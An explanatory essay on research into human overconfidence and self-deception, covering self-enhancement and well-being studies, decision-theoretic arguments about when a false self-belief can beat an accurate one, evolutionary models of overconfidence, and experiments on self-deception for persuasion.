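Having a high opinion of oneself is different from overrating oneself. Suppose Ben and Carla both think they are excellent cooks, and both enjoy giving dinner parties because of it. Ben is right, but Carla isn't. If they enjoy their parties equally, the enjoyment comes from the opinion, and Carla's mistake adds nothing to it.

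Researchers have often measured overrating by subtracting a person's tested ability from their self-rating. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test*, use four invented people to show how this method goes wrong.

| Person | Tested ability | Self-rating | Overrating | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Tom | 5 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
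| Sam | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Ray | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

In this table, happiness is exactly twice the self-rating, and ability has no effect on it. Yet overrating correlates with happiness at 0.38, so a researcher who looked only at the last two columns would report that people who overrate themselves are happier. But Kate overrates herself by 4 and Tom by 1, and Tom is happier. Sam and Tom rate themselves the same and are equally happy, though Sam's self-rating is much less accurate.

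The subtraction can mislead even when real ability makes people happier. Let S be the self-rating, T the tested ability and H happiness, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose H rises by a for each unit of S when T stays the same, and by b for each unit of T when S stays the same. If r is the correlation between S and T, then:

correlation of (S − T) with H = (a − b) × √((1 − r) / 2)

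For intelligence, the correlation r between self-rating and measured ability is about 0.3. Suppose happiness depends on self-rating with a standardized weight a of 0.4, and on ability with a weight b of 0.1. The correlation between happiness and overrating, measured as self-rating minus ability, is then 0.18. This makes overrating look beneficial because opinion matters more than ability, even though, of two people with equally high opinions of themselves, the one who overrates themselves less is happier.

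Humberg and colleagues propose estimating a and b directly instead. They count overrating as beneficial only if a is positive and b is negative, meaning that people with higher opinions of themselves are happier than others of equal ability, and less able people are happier than others with the same opinion of themselves.

Krueger and colleagues, whom they were answering, had said that most researchers in the field mean only a. For some purposes, a is the right thing to ask about. Carla can't become a good cook by tonight. If believing that she is one makes her evening better, the false belief benefits her, even though Ben gets the same pleasure from a true one. The value of b shows why it helps. If b is zero, the belief helps Carla because it is favorable, and being wrong is only how she comes to hold it. She could get the same pleasure by learning to cook, or perhaps by enjoying her friends'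 company and not minding about the food.

### What the later studies found

In 2001, Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer reported two studies of students who overrated themselves. In one, 360 students worked in teams, and those who overrated their own performance felt better in the short term. The other followed students through four years of college. According to Science News' *Self-illusions come back to bite students*, those who began by overrating themselves did no better academically than their realistic or self-critical peers and were no more likely to graduate. As graduation approached, they felt worse and worse about themselves and became less involved in their schoolwork. Robins suggested that such students engage with a task until poor results threaten their self-view, then withdraw emotionally.

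This counts against the idea that illusions improve performance, at least in college, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the decline in self-regard. A student who arrives with an unusually high opinion of herself is likely to be closer to average a few years later, whatever the reason, just as very tall parents tend to have somewhat shorter children.

Taylor, Lerner and colleagues studied 92 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, after screening out anyone with serious mental health problems (*Portrait of the Self-Enhancer*, 2003). Participants compared themselves with the average student on 42 traits and completed two other measures of self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself in a flattering light. People whose combined self-enhancement score was one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.68 standard deviations higher on mental health questionnaires.

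The relationship was much weaker when other people judged the participants' health. Two judges watched recorded interviews, and the coefficient for their ratings was 0.23. A clinician and the same two judges also rated written accounts of participants' earliest memories, and the coefficients were 0.10 and −0.07, neither distinguishable from zero. The clinician complained that he had too little information, so the memories may have been a poor test. But the weaker results suggest that much of the 0.68 arose because participants filled in both sets of questionnaires themselves.

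Friends also rated fifty-five of the participants. Taylor and colleagues measured overrating as the part of each self-rating that the friend's rating did not predict. This measure correlated at 0.94 with the original self-ratings. When a person and their friend agree only weakly, removing the friend's view changes little, so the measure mostly reflects how highly people rate themselves. The study therefore could not separate high opinions from inflated ones. Taylor and colleagues wrote that it may not matter whether self-enhancement is accurate, in which case the benefit does not come from error. They also noted that mental health might lead people to think well of themselves, rather than the reverse.

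*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined 299 samples with 126,916 people. Self-enhancement had a correlation of 0.18 with self-reported well-being, accounting for about 3 percent of the differences between people. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects on his blog, Replication Index, that most studies of positive illusions measure well-being by self-ratings, and people who overrate themselves may also overrate their own happiness. Dufner and colleagues checked this with ratings by others, and found a correlation of 0.12 in 29 studies that used reports from other people and 0.25 in six that used judgments by trained mental health experts. In ten studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement predicted later well-being with a coefficient of 0.14 after controlling for initial well-being.

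Strangers viewed people who overrated themselves slightly more favorably (a correlation of 0.11), but people who had met them before did not (−0.04). People who overrated themselves on qualities such as competence and drive came across as more competent and assertive (0.21) but less warm (−0.10).

Dufner and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies found harm. In three studies that used other people's ratings both as the yardstick for overrating and as the measure of well-being, overrating and well-being had a correlation of −0.17. Someone whom others dislike gets low ratings on both, so she appears to overrate herself and to be badly adjusted even if her view of herself is correct.

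The positive correlation between self-enhancement and well-being is therefore small but fairly robust. It is less clear how this correlation bears on error, because most of the studies used questionnaires, such as narcissism scales, that don't check people's answers against the facts. In the 25 studies that did use an external measure, the correlation with self-reported well-being was 0.20, and Dufner and colleagues conclude that actual ability does not explain the link. That conclusion is reasonable, but their preferred method compares self-ratings while holding ability constant, so it estimates a but not b.

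In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?* (2019), Humberg, Dufner and colleagues tested whether a high opinion of oneself helps or harms, whether overrating oneself helps or harms, and whether accuracy or slight overrating is best. Across five studies with 2,823 participants, they compared people's self-ratings with their actual reasoning ability and vocabulary, and examined six indicators of personal and social adjustment. How favorably people saw themselves was the best predictor of most indicators. Overrating had a few specific effects, and the evidence generally went against the ideas that accuracy or slight overrating is best. Joyce He and Stéphane Côté at the University of Toronto ran a similar test of five theories, and the results did not support the existing theories, according to The Varsity's *Self-insight is not as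 important as your teachers have said* (2019).

The competitive test is the best evidence that positivity matters more than error, and it counts against the view that accuracy is good for well-being. But it measured people's opinions of themselves without changing them, so it can't show whether a high opinion of oneself makes people happy or happy people come to think well of themselves. It also concerned abilities that are fairly safe to be wrong about. Overrating one's swimming is more likely to do serious harm than overrating one's vocabulary.

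### Credit for success and blame for failure

Self-serving attribution, or crediting successes to oneself and blaming failures on circumstances, is one way to keep a high opinion of oneself when results are mixed. A salesman may put his good months down to talent and his bad months down to the economy. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but together they leave him with a view of his ability that no run of bad months could change.

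Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, combined 266 studies to measure how much more people explained good events than bad events by something lasting in themselves. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. It was 1.05 in samples from the United States, 0.30 in Asian samples and 0.21 in people with depression.

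These figures show that the habit is common, but they don't measure how often it leads to a false belief. A student who has passed nine exams and fails the tenth is probably right to credit the passes to ability and suspect a bad night's sleep before the failure. Identifying errors would require knowing why each event happened. The low figure for depressed people could mean that depression removes the habit or that the habit protects against depression.

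An experiment by McFarland and Ross, which Taylor and Brown cite, gives better evidence of cause. They arranged for people to succeed or fail at a laboratory task and led them to attribute the result either to themselves or to the task. People who credited themselves for a success felt better than those who credited the task, and people who blamed the task for a failure felt less bad than those who blamed themselves. So a self-serving explanation can improve mood. But the experiment didn't compare true explanations with false ones, and it measured feelings, not later achievement. A salesman who blames the economy for poor sales may feel better but keep using a pitch that doesn't work.

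People don't always protect themselves in this way. Taylor and Brown note that some people exaggerate their part in very bad events that happen to them, perhaps because it is easier to believe they had some control.

### When both sides flatter themselves

A related bias affects how people judge their own side of a dispute. Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from the driver of a car. Participants played the two sides in pairs. Each pair read the same evidence and had 30 minutes to settle, with real money at stake and legal costs that grew as they delayed. If they failed to agree, the defendant paid the plaintiff the amount that a judge had awarded after seeing the same evidence. Before negotiating, each participant privately guessed the judge's award and earned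 a small payment for a close guess.

Some pairs learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, and others learned it afterward. When players learned their side first, their guesses were about $18,500 apart on average, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterward, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 percent failed to settle. Both groups had the same evidence and incentives, so the difference came from how people read the evidence once they had a side to favor. The bias also cost both players money, because delay and failure to settle were expensive.

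Warning people about the bias didn't help, apparently because they expected it in their opponent and not in themselves. In one experiment, asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent.

Unlike most research on positive illusions, these experiments changed how biased people were and measured the results in money. They tested people's beliefs about their prospects in a dispute, not about their ability. In most pairs both players were probably biased, so the experiments don't show how a biased negotiator would do against an unbiased one, who might give way to an opponent's sincere conviction.

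### How to isolate the effect of error

To test whether overrating oneself helps, an experiment has to change people's opinions of their ability without changing the ability itself. False praise would do this, but it requires lying to participants, who may see through it. Because every short test involves some luck, a more honest experimenter could give everyone two versions of the same test and tell each person one of her two scores, chosen by a coin toss. People of equal ability would then form different opinions of themselves by chance. A much longer test, whose results stay hidden from the participants, would show how accurate those opinions were.

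For happiness, the experimenter could then estimate a and b as Humberg and colleagues propose. The coin toss would address the worry that happiness causes the high opinion. The estimate of b would still be only a correlation unless the experimenter also changed people's ability, for example by training half of them.

To test whether overrating oneself improves practical results, an experiment should compare people who have inflated beliefs with people who have accurate beliefs and a decision rule that suits those beliefs. Suppose participants pay a small fee for each puzzle they attempt and win a larger prize for each one they solve. One group has accurate beliefs about its chances and another has inflated beliefs, and both decide for themselves which puzzles to attempt. A third group has accurate beliefs, and the experimenter tells it what chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. The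 experiment should run long enough for the harms of overrating to appear, since in Robins and Beer's work they took years.

Suppose the accurate group earns $10 on average and the inflated group earns $13. People who decide in their usual way then benefit from overrating themselves. If the accurate group with the better rule also earns $13, the false belief only substituted for the rule and was unnecessary. If that group earns $11, the rule accounts for $1 of the $3 gain, and the other $2 came from something the false belief supplied and the rule didn't, such as steadier nerves or greater persistence.

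## When a false self-belief beats an accurate one

Whether an accurate person with a good decision rule can match someone who overrates herself is partly a mathematical question. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person who can choose among her options never does worse, on average, by looking at free information first. The philosophers Janina Hosiasson and Frank Ramsey had reached this result earlier, Hosiasson in a neglected 1931 article discussed in Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), and Ramsey in notes he never published.

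Good's result applies to facts about oneself as much as to any other information. A false self-belief can therefore be more useful than an accurate one only where one of the result's assumptions fails.

### Why free information doesn't hurt

Rosa restores antique clocks. A dealer offers her a broken one. She would make $300 if she fixed it and lose $100 in parts if she failed. Her chance of success is 70 percent if clocks by this maker suit her and 10 percent if they don't. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, so she puts her chance at 40 percent, and the job is worth 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60 on average.

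Now let her try out a spare movement by the same maker, for free, and learn which it is. If the clocks suit her, she takes the job, which is then worth $180 on average. If they don't, the job would lose her $60 on average, so she turns it down and gets nothing. The two cases average $90, so knowing her own ability is worth $30 to her. If her worse chance had been 30 percent instead of 10, she would have taken the job either way and gained nothing from the trial. But it couldn't have hurt her, because after the trial she can still choose whatever she would have chosen without it. In general:

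average over the results of (value of the best option given each result) ≥ value of the option that is best on average

This holds on average, as calculated with the agent's own probabilities. A trial on a bad day can mislead Rosa, and if she misunderstands what the results mean, more trials may not help her. Pettigrew (2024) also notes in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that this can fail under some rival theories of rational choice, such as Lara Buchak's, which lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes.

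The proof also assumes that Rosa picks the option her beliefs favor and carries out her choice. The information must cost her nothing and change nothing except her beliefs. For example, it must not make her hands shake or change what the dealer offers.

Information often costs something. If the trial took up a day's work worth $50, Rosa should skip it, since $90 − $50 is less than $60. She would remain ignorant, but her estimate of a 40 percent chance would still be right for what she knows. The cost of information is a good reason to have a vague self-model, but a further argument is needed to justify a false one.

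### When one mistake costs more than another

Evolutionary psychologists call one such argument error management theory. In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle argued that when one mistake is regularly worse than its opposite, natural selection favors minds that lean toward the less serious one. People cough when there is nothing to clear, because a needless cough does little harm and an infection can do a lot. Haselton and Nettle applied the same reasoning to beliefs, including men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest in them.

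Rosa's costs are unequal too. Turning down a clock she could have fixed costs her $300, and taking one she can't fix costs her $100, so a job is worth taking whenever her chance of success is above 100 / (100 + 300), or 25 percent. If she only takes jobs when she thinks her chance is better than even, overrating every chance by 25 points would lead her to the right jobs. She would choose the same jobs if she estimated her chances accurately and took any above 25 percent.

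McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, argue against Haselton and Nettle that astonishing behavior can follow from perfectly accurate beliefs. Haselton and Nettle had defined adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. By that definition, a man who approaches every woman in a bar believes they are all interested, even if he expects nearly all of them to turn him down. McKay and Efferson imagine a George Clooney who thinks a missed opportunity is so much worse than a slap that he will approach a woman if there is even a 1 percent chance she is interested. If he correctly believes that 2 percent of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98 percent of the time.

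An agent can look very optimistic even when one mistake is only moderately worse than the other. If one mistake is z times as bad as the other, risking the lesser one is justified when the chance of success is at least 1 / (1 + z). This threshold is 50 percent when the mistakes are equally bad, 25 percent when z = 3, and 10 percent when z = 9. The first tripling of z lowers the threshold by 25 percentage points, and the second lowers it by only 15.

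This makes it hard to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. If Rosa takes on 40 percent jobs, she might be overrating her skill, overrating the profit, or wrongly thinking that these are among the jobs with a large profit. McKay and Efferson show that infinitely many combinations of these beliefs can produce the same behavior. Even a laboratory experiment may not reveal what people believe. Wilke and Barrett (2009) had people predict the next item in sequences that were as random as coin tosses, and the participants tended to bet that streaks would continue. A false belief about streaks could explain this, but every guess had the same chance of winning, so people who knew the sequence was random could also bet on streaks without lowering their chances.

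McKay and Efferson leave open the possibility of useful false beliefs, but conclude that anyone who proposes one must name a constraint that keeps accurate beliefs, or a better rule, out of reach. For example, the brain circuitry for accurate estimates might require too many resources. An animal that can't avoid misjudging when an approaching object will arrive is better off expecting it too early than too late. But an animal that judged the time correctly and moved out of the way a little early would do better still.

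Inflating a belief is also a poor way to correct a bad decision rule, because the same belief affects many decisions. Suppose Rosa's next client owns a valuable clock, and she would earn $100 for fixing it but owe $300 for ruining it. She should now accept only if her chance of success is above 75 percent. Her true chance is 40 percent, but she overestimates it by 25 points and believes it is 65 percent. Under her usual rule she accepts, and she loses $140 on average. With accurate beliefs and a rule that accounted for the stakes, she would decline.

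### When belief changes effort

Rosa carries out whatever she decides, but many people don't. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole show how accurate self-knowledge can harm people who don't follow through on their decisions.

Maya is preparing for a piano competition. A month of practice is unpleasant enough that she would pay $30 to avoid it, and winning is worth $100 to her. Before the month begins, she thinks practice is worthwhile if her chance of winning is above 30 percent. But when she sits down at the piano, the discomfort is immediate and the prize is distant, and she counts distant things at half their value. Now she practices only if her chance × $100 × ½ is more than $30, which means a chance above 60 percent. So if she knows her chance is between 30 and 60 percent, she plans to practice but doesn't do it.

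In the table below, Maya starts by believing that her chance is 65 percent on average, for one of two reasons. Each amount is her estimate, before the month begins, of what that situation is worth to her.

| What her chance might be | If she never finds out | If she finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or 80%, equally likely | $35 | $25 |
| 20% (one in four) or 80% (three in four) | $35 | $37.50 |

If Maya never finds out, she believes her chance is 65 percent and practices. In the top row, finding out hurts because she gives up when she learns that her chance is 50 percent, although practicing would have been worth $20 on average. In the bottom row, finding out helps because it saves her from practicing when her chance is 20 percent. Bénabou and Tirole call the two effects confidence maintenance and overconfidence, and which is larger depends on how likely the middling chances are. If Maya didn't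 overweight the present, only the danger of overconfidence would remain and information would never hurt her. Information also can't hurt someone whose confidence is already too low for her to practice, since good news might get her started.

A false belief can have the same effect as ignorance. If Maya's chance is 50 percent but she believes it is 65, she practices and is $20 better off on average. If she knew her true chance, telling her to adopt a 30 percent rule wouldn't help, because she already accepts that rule and fails to follow it. She could instead give a friend $10 to keep if she skips practice. Skipping would then cost her $10 at once, while her impatience would make practicing seem like a net loss of $5, so she would practice even though she knew her true chance. She needs the false belief only if she can't make a commitment like this.

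It is harder to explain how a reasonable person could keep the false belief. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people can make bad news easier to forget, for example by avoiding reminders of it, but know they tend to do this. In a group of 100 pianists, for example, 60 might receive a discouraging report that puts their chance of success at 50 percent, while the other 40 receive no report and have an 80 percent chance. If all 60 forget the report, no pianist remembers one, but each knows she may have received one and forgotten it. So each sensibly puts her chance at 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 percent, and all of them practice. Sixty overrate themselves by 12 points and 40 underrate themselves by 18, so their beliefs are right on average although most of them think too well of themselves.

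Forgetting discouraging reports stops helping if they are common. With 70 such reports, the estimate falls to 59 percent and nobody practices, including the 30 pianists who had an 80 percent chance. Those 30 remember no discouraging report, but neither does anyone else, so they can't infer that their chances are good. Charles Darwin took the opposite approach and immediately wrote down facts that went against his theories, because he had noticed that he forgot them more easily than favorable ones.

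### When belief changes performance

Confidence could also affect how well a person does something, apart from how hard she tries. Compte and Postlewaite (2004), in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, model a lawyer who argues better when she remembers winning. She sometimes puts a lost case down to unusual circumstances, such as a hostile jury, and leaves it out when she thinks about her record. If she leaves out a share γ of her losses and truly wins a share ρ of her cases, the share she remembers winning is:

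remembered share = ρ / (ρ + (1 − γ)(1 − ρ))

Compte and Postlewaite first consider a lawyer whose confidence has no effect in court. Forgetting losses can then only harm her, because it leads her to accept cases she should refuse. They then let her true chance of winning rise with the share of wins among the cases she remembers, and prove that some forgetting always makes her better off in the long run.

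An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose her true chance of winning a case is 40 percent plus one-fifth of the share of her cases she remembers winning. A win is worth $10,000. Taking a case means giving up other work worth between $0 and $10,000, with every amount equally likely. She takes the case if she expects to earn more from it than from the other work.

| The lawyer | Share of losses she forgets | Chance she believes she has | True chance | Average gain per case offered |
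|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0% | 50% | 50% | $1,250 |
| Somewhat optimistic | 28% | 60% | 52% | $1,320 |
| Very optimistic | 85% | 90% | 58% | $1,170 |

A slightly optimistic lawyer loses almost nothing through bad decisions, because the extra cases she accepts nearly break even. Her optimism also improves her chances in every case she takes. As her optimism grows, the extra cases get worse, and a very optimistic lawyer earns less than an accurate one, although she wins more often.

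A lawyer's optimism can last because she rarely gets clear feedback, and when she loses, she can keep blaming the jury. Someone who sets his watch ahead can easily check the real time, so he soon learns to subtract the difference.

Compte and Postlewaite point out that the lawyer benefits from her rosy memories, not from the overconfident choices they lead to. If the somewhat optimistic lawyer could keep her confidence in court but use her true 52 percent chance when choosing cases, she would earn $1,352 per case offered, more than any lawyer in the table. It isn't obvious that people can separate the two this way. A lawyer who reminds herself in the office that her memories flatter her may remember it in front of the judge. But athletes and musicians sometimes treat planning and performing as separate frames of mind, so it may be partly possible.

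The model depends on confidence improving performance, but Compte and Postlewaite cite only indirect evidence for this. In experiments by Steele and Aronson, Black students did worse on hard verbal problems when the researchers described the test as a measure of ability. In another study, people reacted more slowly after watching an upsetting film than after watching a winning soccer team and a puppy. These experiments changed people's stress or mood but did not raise their estimates of their own ability. Tenney, Logg and Moore also caution that although confident students do better on tests, something else, such as skill, could be producing both the confidence and the results.

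### When two rivals want the same thing

The people described so far compete against a task. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, which *Nature* published in 2011, ask what happens when the prize also depends on whether a rival backs down. Their model works like this:

1. Two individuals meet over a resource worth r. Each has a strength, θ, and the stronger would win a fight.
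2. Each sees the other's strength with an error. In the simplest version it seems too high or too low by an amount ε, with equal probability.
3. Each sees its own strength as θ + k. An individual with k = 0 is unbiased, one with a positive k is overconfident, and one with a negative k is underconfident.
4. Each claims the resource if it seems to itself to be the stronger.
5. If only one claims, it gets r for free. If both claim, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger gets r. If neither claims, neither gets anything.
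6. Individuals with better results leave more copies of themselves, and mutants with new values of k keep appearing.

An individual's average result is therefore:

P(wins a fight) × (r − c) − P(loses a fight) × c + P(claims unopposed) × r

Johnson and Fowler worked out which populations can resist every mutant. The answer depends on how large the prize is compared with the loss from fighting.

| r / c | Populations that last |
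|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident by exactly ε |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mix of overconfident and underconfident individuals; if ε is small, an unbiased population can also last |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident; for moderate ε, a mix of unbiased and very underconfident individuals can also last |

An individual with k = ε never gives way to a weaker rival, because even when it overrates the rival by ε, it overrates itself by the same amount. Any more confidence would only lead it into fights with stronger rivals. In a population where everyone has k = ε, the stronger of the two always claims, so a weaker individual that claims always ends up in a fight and loses it. A large enough prize makes up for these defeats, because the same overconfidence keeps the individual from ever conceding a prize it could win.

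When errors vary smoothly in size instead of always being ε, an unbiased population lasts only at the exact balance point, where r/c is about 0.7. Overconfidence wins above that point and underconfidence wins below it. Greater uncertainty about rivals strengthens the bias in either direction. The threshold is about the same with three competitors, but it falls to 0.45 if competing harms winners only a fifth as much as it harms losers.

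The mechanism is easier to see when all rivals are equally strong. Suppose the prize is worth 10 points and a fight takes 4 points from each side. Each rival's impression of the other is pure noise, so an unbiased individual thinks it is stronger, and claims the prize, half the time. An individual gains 10/2 − 4 = 1 point on average from a fight and 10 from an unopposed claim.

| | Against unbiased rivals | Against rivals who always claim |
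|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Always claims | 5.50 | 1.00 |

When everyone is unbiased, each individual fights in a quarter of its meetings, for an average payoff of 1, and claims unopposed in another quarter, for a payoff of 10. Its average payoff is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. An individual among them so overconfident that it always claims gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. Because it does twice as well, overconfidence spreads until everyone always claims and averages 1. Anyone who went back to the unbiased rule would then do worse, averaging 0.5. Selection favors overconfidence at every step, but the population ends up worse off than when it started.

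### What the accurate rival would do

In these contests, as with Rosa's clocks, the false belief makes up for a poor rule. The unbiased individuals in the table claim only when they think they would win. An individual that knew it was exactly as strong as its rival could reason that a claim is worth 1 if the rival also claims and 10 if it doesn't, both better than nothing. It would then always claim and get 5.5.

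van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, a commentary that appeared alongside the *Nature* paper, raise this objection to the full model. The winning behavior could come from a simple rule combined with overconfidence, or from an accurate individual that understands the odds and fights even rivals who seem slightly stronger. Someone who only watched the fights could not tell which it was.

The odds bear them out. Put an accurate individual into a population where everyone is overconfident by ε, and let it meet a rival who seems stronger by less than ε. The rival may really be stronger, in which case it will claim and win, and the accurate individual loses c by claiming. Or the rival may be weaker and only seem stronger. It then claims half the time, so claiming is worth r − c/2 on average. The rival is at least as likely to be weaker as stronger, because small differences in strength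 are more common than large ones. At even odds, claiming is worth:

½ × (r − c/2) − ½ × c = r/2 − 3c/4

This is positive whenever r/c is above 3/2, the same threshold above which Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence takes over. (Their supplement gives r/4 instead of r/2, but that counts a fight the individual would win as a loss.) Since rivals in this model can't see each other's beliefs, Good's result applies, and an accurate individual that works out the odds never does worse than an overconfident one.

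Johnson and Fowler accept that their overconfident individuals behave as if they were calculating, but reply that calculating is much harder, and that evolution may have favored the shortcut because it was less demanding, faster or easier to reach by mutation. That is a reasonable guess about animals with small brains and little time. But it shifts the argument from the benefits of overconfidence to the demands of thinking, which their model does not include. In 2013, Marshall and colleagues similarly found the explanations based on conflict incomplete, and asked for theories of how the mechanisms that produce behavior limit what can evolve.

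*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) simulated wars between states and found that overconfident states came to outnumber unbiased and underconfident ones. To the extent that overconfidence helped by making states readier to attack, an accurate state that was equally ready to attack would have done as well.

Van Veelen and Nowak mention another way overconfidence can spread, even when it lowers the average payoff. Suppose a gamble costs 1 and returns 20 with a probability of 4 percent, so each attempt loses 0.2 on average. A hundred accurate agents decline it, and a hundred overconfident agents each try it once. The overconfident group ends up poorer on average, but there is a 98 percent chance that at least one member wins and becomes richer than every accurate agent. A process that copies only the top performer will therefore almost always copy an overconfident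 agent. An accurate agent that cared only about coming first would also take the gamble.

### When rivals can see the bias

If rivals can see how confident an individual is, that confidence can change how they act. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to Maximize If You Must* that in almost every game, some distortion of a player's view of its own payoffs benefits that player, because its opponents adjust what they do. The distortion helps by committing the player to something it might otherwise back out of. Selection by results doesn't eliminate such distortions.

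If fighting in the toy contest takes 6 from each side instead of 4, a fight between equals loses each side 1 on average, so an accurate individual that expects its rival to claim will stay out. An overconfident individual that believes it wins 80 percent of its fights thinks a fight is worth 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2, so it claims whatever its rival does. If an accurate rival can see that it will always claim, the rival stays out and the overconfident individual takes the 10 without a fight. If the rival can't see this and claims half of the time, the overconfident individual averages only 4.5.

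The accurate counterpart can announce that it will always claim, but its rival knows this is a bluff, because the accurate individual will prefer to withdraw once a fight is certain. The overconfident individual would mean it. To be as credible, the accurate individual has to bind itself in a way that its rival can see. For example, it could deposit 3 with a third party and forfeit the money if it withdraws. It would then lose 3 by withdrawing and only 1 by fighting, so it would fight. Its rival would therefore stay out, and the accurate individual would collect the same 10 as the overconfident one.

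Visible overconfidence has limits even where no such deposit is possible. When two visibly overconfident individuals meet, neither gives way, and each loses 1 on average. Visible overconfidence also deters nobody if the cost of fighting is low. At the original cost of 4, an accurate rival gains 1 on average by fighting, so it claims no matter how determined its opponent looks. An individual that can convincingly fake confidence also has less need to be overconfident. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) let both traits evolve together, and bluffing tended to reach higher levels than overconfidence.

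### When accuracy cannot match the error

Sometimes no real agent could be like the accurate counterpart, and an agent that gave up its false self-belief would do worse. This can happen under any of the following conditions:

1. **The agent cannot change its decision rule.** It uses one cutoff whatever the stakes, and correcting the cutoff is harder than inflating the belief. To check, change the stakes and see whether its choices follow.
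2. **The agent cannot carry out the plan that accurate beliefs recommend.** It also has no deposit, deadline or supervisor to hold it to the plan. If adding one brings an accurate agent up to the same results, the error was replaceable.
3. **The belief itself improves performance.** The agent also can't get the same calm or concentration in another way, or keep its confidence while working apart from the estimates it uses when choosing what to attempt.
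4. **Others can see the belief and respond to it.** The agent also has no other way to convince them that it will go through with what it threatens or promises.
5. **Accuracy costs more than it earns.** Finding out the truth, or working out the best choice from it, uses up more time or effort than the better choices bring in, and the cheaper method happens to err in a helpful direction.

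## Believing something false about oneself in order to persuade others

People often try to convince others that they are more skilled, honest or loyal than they are. In 1976, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that this is why they deceive themselves, in one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals often deceive each other, natural selection favors animals that notice deception. Because an animal can't give away a truth it doesn't know, selection then also favors some self-deception.

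Trivers later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that liars show signs of lying, that lying takes mental effort, and that people punish a lie more than an honest mistake. Someone who believes her own false story avoids these problems and can show more confidence than is justified.

Suppose Nina applies for a job as an interpreter and says that her Portuguese is excellent when it is only fair. If she knows she is exaggerating, she has to keep her voice steady, remember what she has claimed and avoid awkward questions. She doesn't have to do any of this if she believes her own claim.

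### What the hypothesis requires

Whether Nina gains from believing the claim depends on her alternatives. Suppose the job is worth $1,000 to her, and the strain of lying is as bad for her as losing $20.

| What Nina does | Chance of getting the job | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 40% | $400 |
| Lies | 50% | $480 |
| Believes the claim | 60% | $600, minus what the false belief costs her elsewhere |

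Believing beats lying here if the false belief costs her less than $120 elsewhere. In general, let V be the value of persuading someone, s the chance that a sincere false claim succeeds, and l the chance that a lie succeeds. Let c be the cost of lying and d the cost of acting on the false belief. A sincere error beats a lie when:

(s − l) × V + c > d

Self-deception helps someone persuade others only if listeners can detect at least some lies or lying is hard work, and only if the false belief does little damage elsewhere. If interviewers believed Nina's lie as often as her sincere error, self-deception would save her only the $20 strain of lying.

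The damage elsewhere can be large because, as with Rosa's clocks, the same belief affects many decisions. Nina's belief could lead her to skip language classes or accept work in a courtroom.

Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts Trivers's argument only where an audience is trying to detect deception. Otherwise, he says, a better decision rule can always achieve what a false belief would. He also distinguishes self-deception from simple error. A self-deceiver, in his strict sense, holds an accurate belief as well as the false one, and the part of the mind with the accurate belief controls what the other part learns. The accurate belief could limit the damage by keeping the person in touch with reality.

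Nina's accurate counterpart has a harder problem than the accurate contestants competing for a prize. They could match an overconfident contestant by making a deposit that they would forfeit if they withdrew, because their rivals only needed to know what they would do. An interviewer wants to know how good her Portuguese is, and a deposit wouldn't improve it, so she would have to be a good liar to match Nina.

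### Whether the need to persuade makes people overconfident

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested whether people deceive themselves in order to persuade others. In Munich, 288 participants took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. The other half knew nothing about the meetings. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and more accurate estimates earned more money on average.

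Two of every four people are in the top two, so accurate estimates of one's chance of being there would average 50 percent. People who didn't know about the meetings averaged 57.8 percent, and those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0 percent. This difference is no longer statistically significant if one person in the first group, who estimated 5 percent, is left out. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8 against 54.4 percent.

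The payment for accuracy makes it less likely that people were merely talking themselves up. The Alignment Forum's *Self-Deception* (2020) warns that someone may believe she has deceived herself when she hasn't. It gives the example of a woman who said she had come to believe in God but talked only about the benefits of believing. Paying for accurate estimates gives people a reason to report what they expect instead of what they would like to believe.

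The payment was small, though. Someone whose estimate was 12 points too high lost only about two cents on average, while each extra percentage point in the chance of winning the €15 was worth 15 cents. The experiment therefore shows that people become more confident when a false belief loses them almost no money, but not that they would do so if acting on it could lose them their job or savings.

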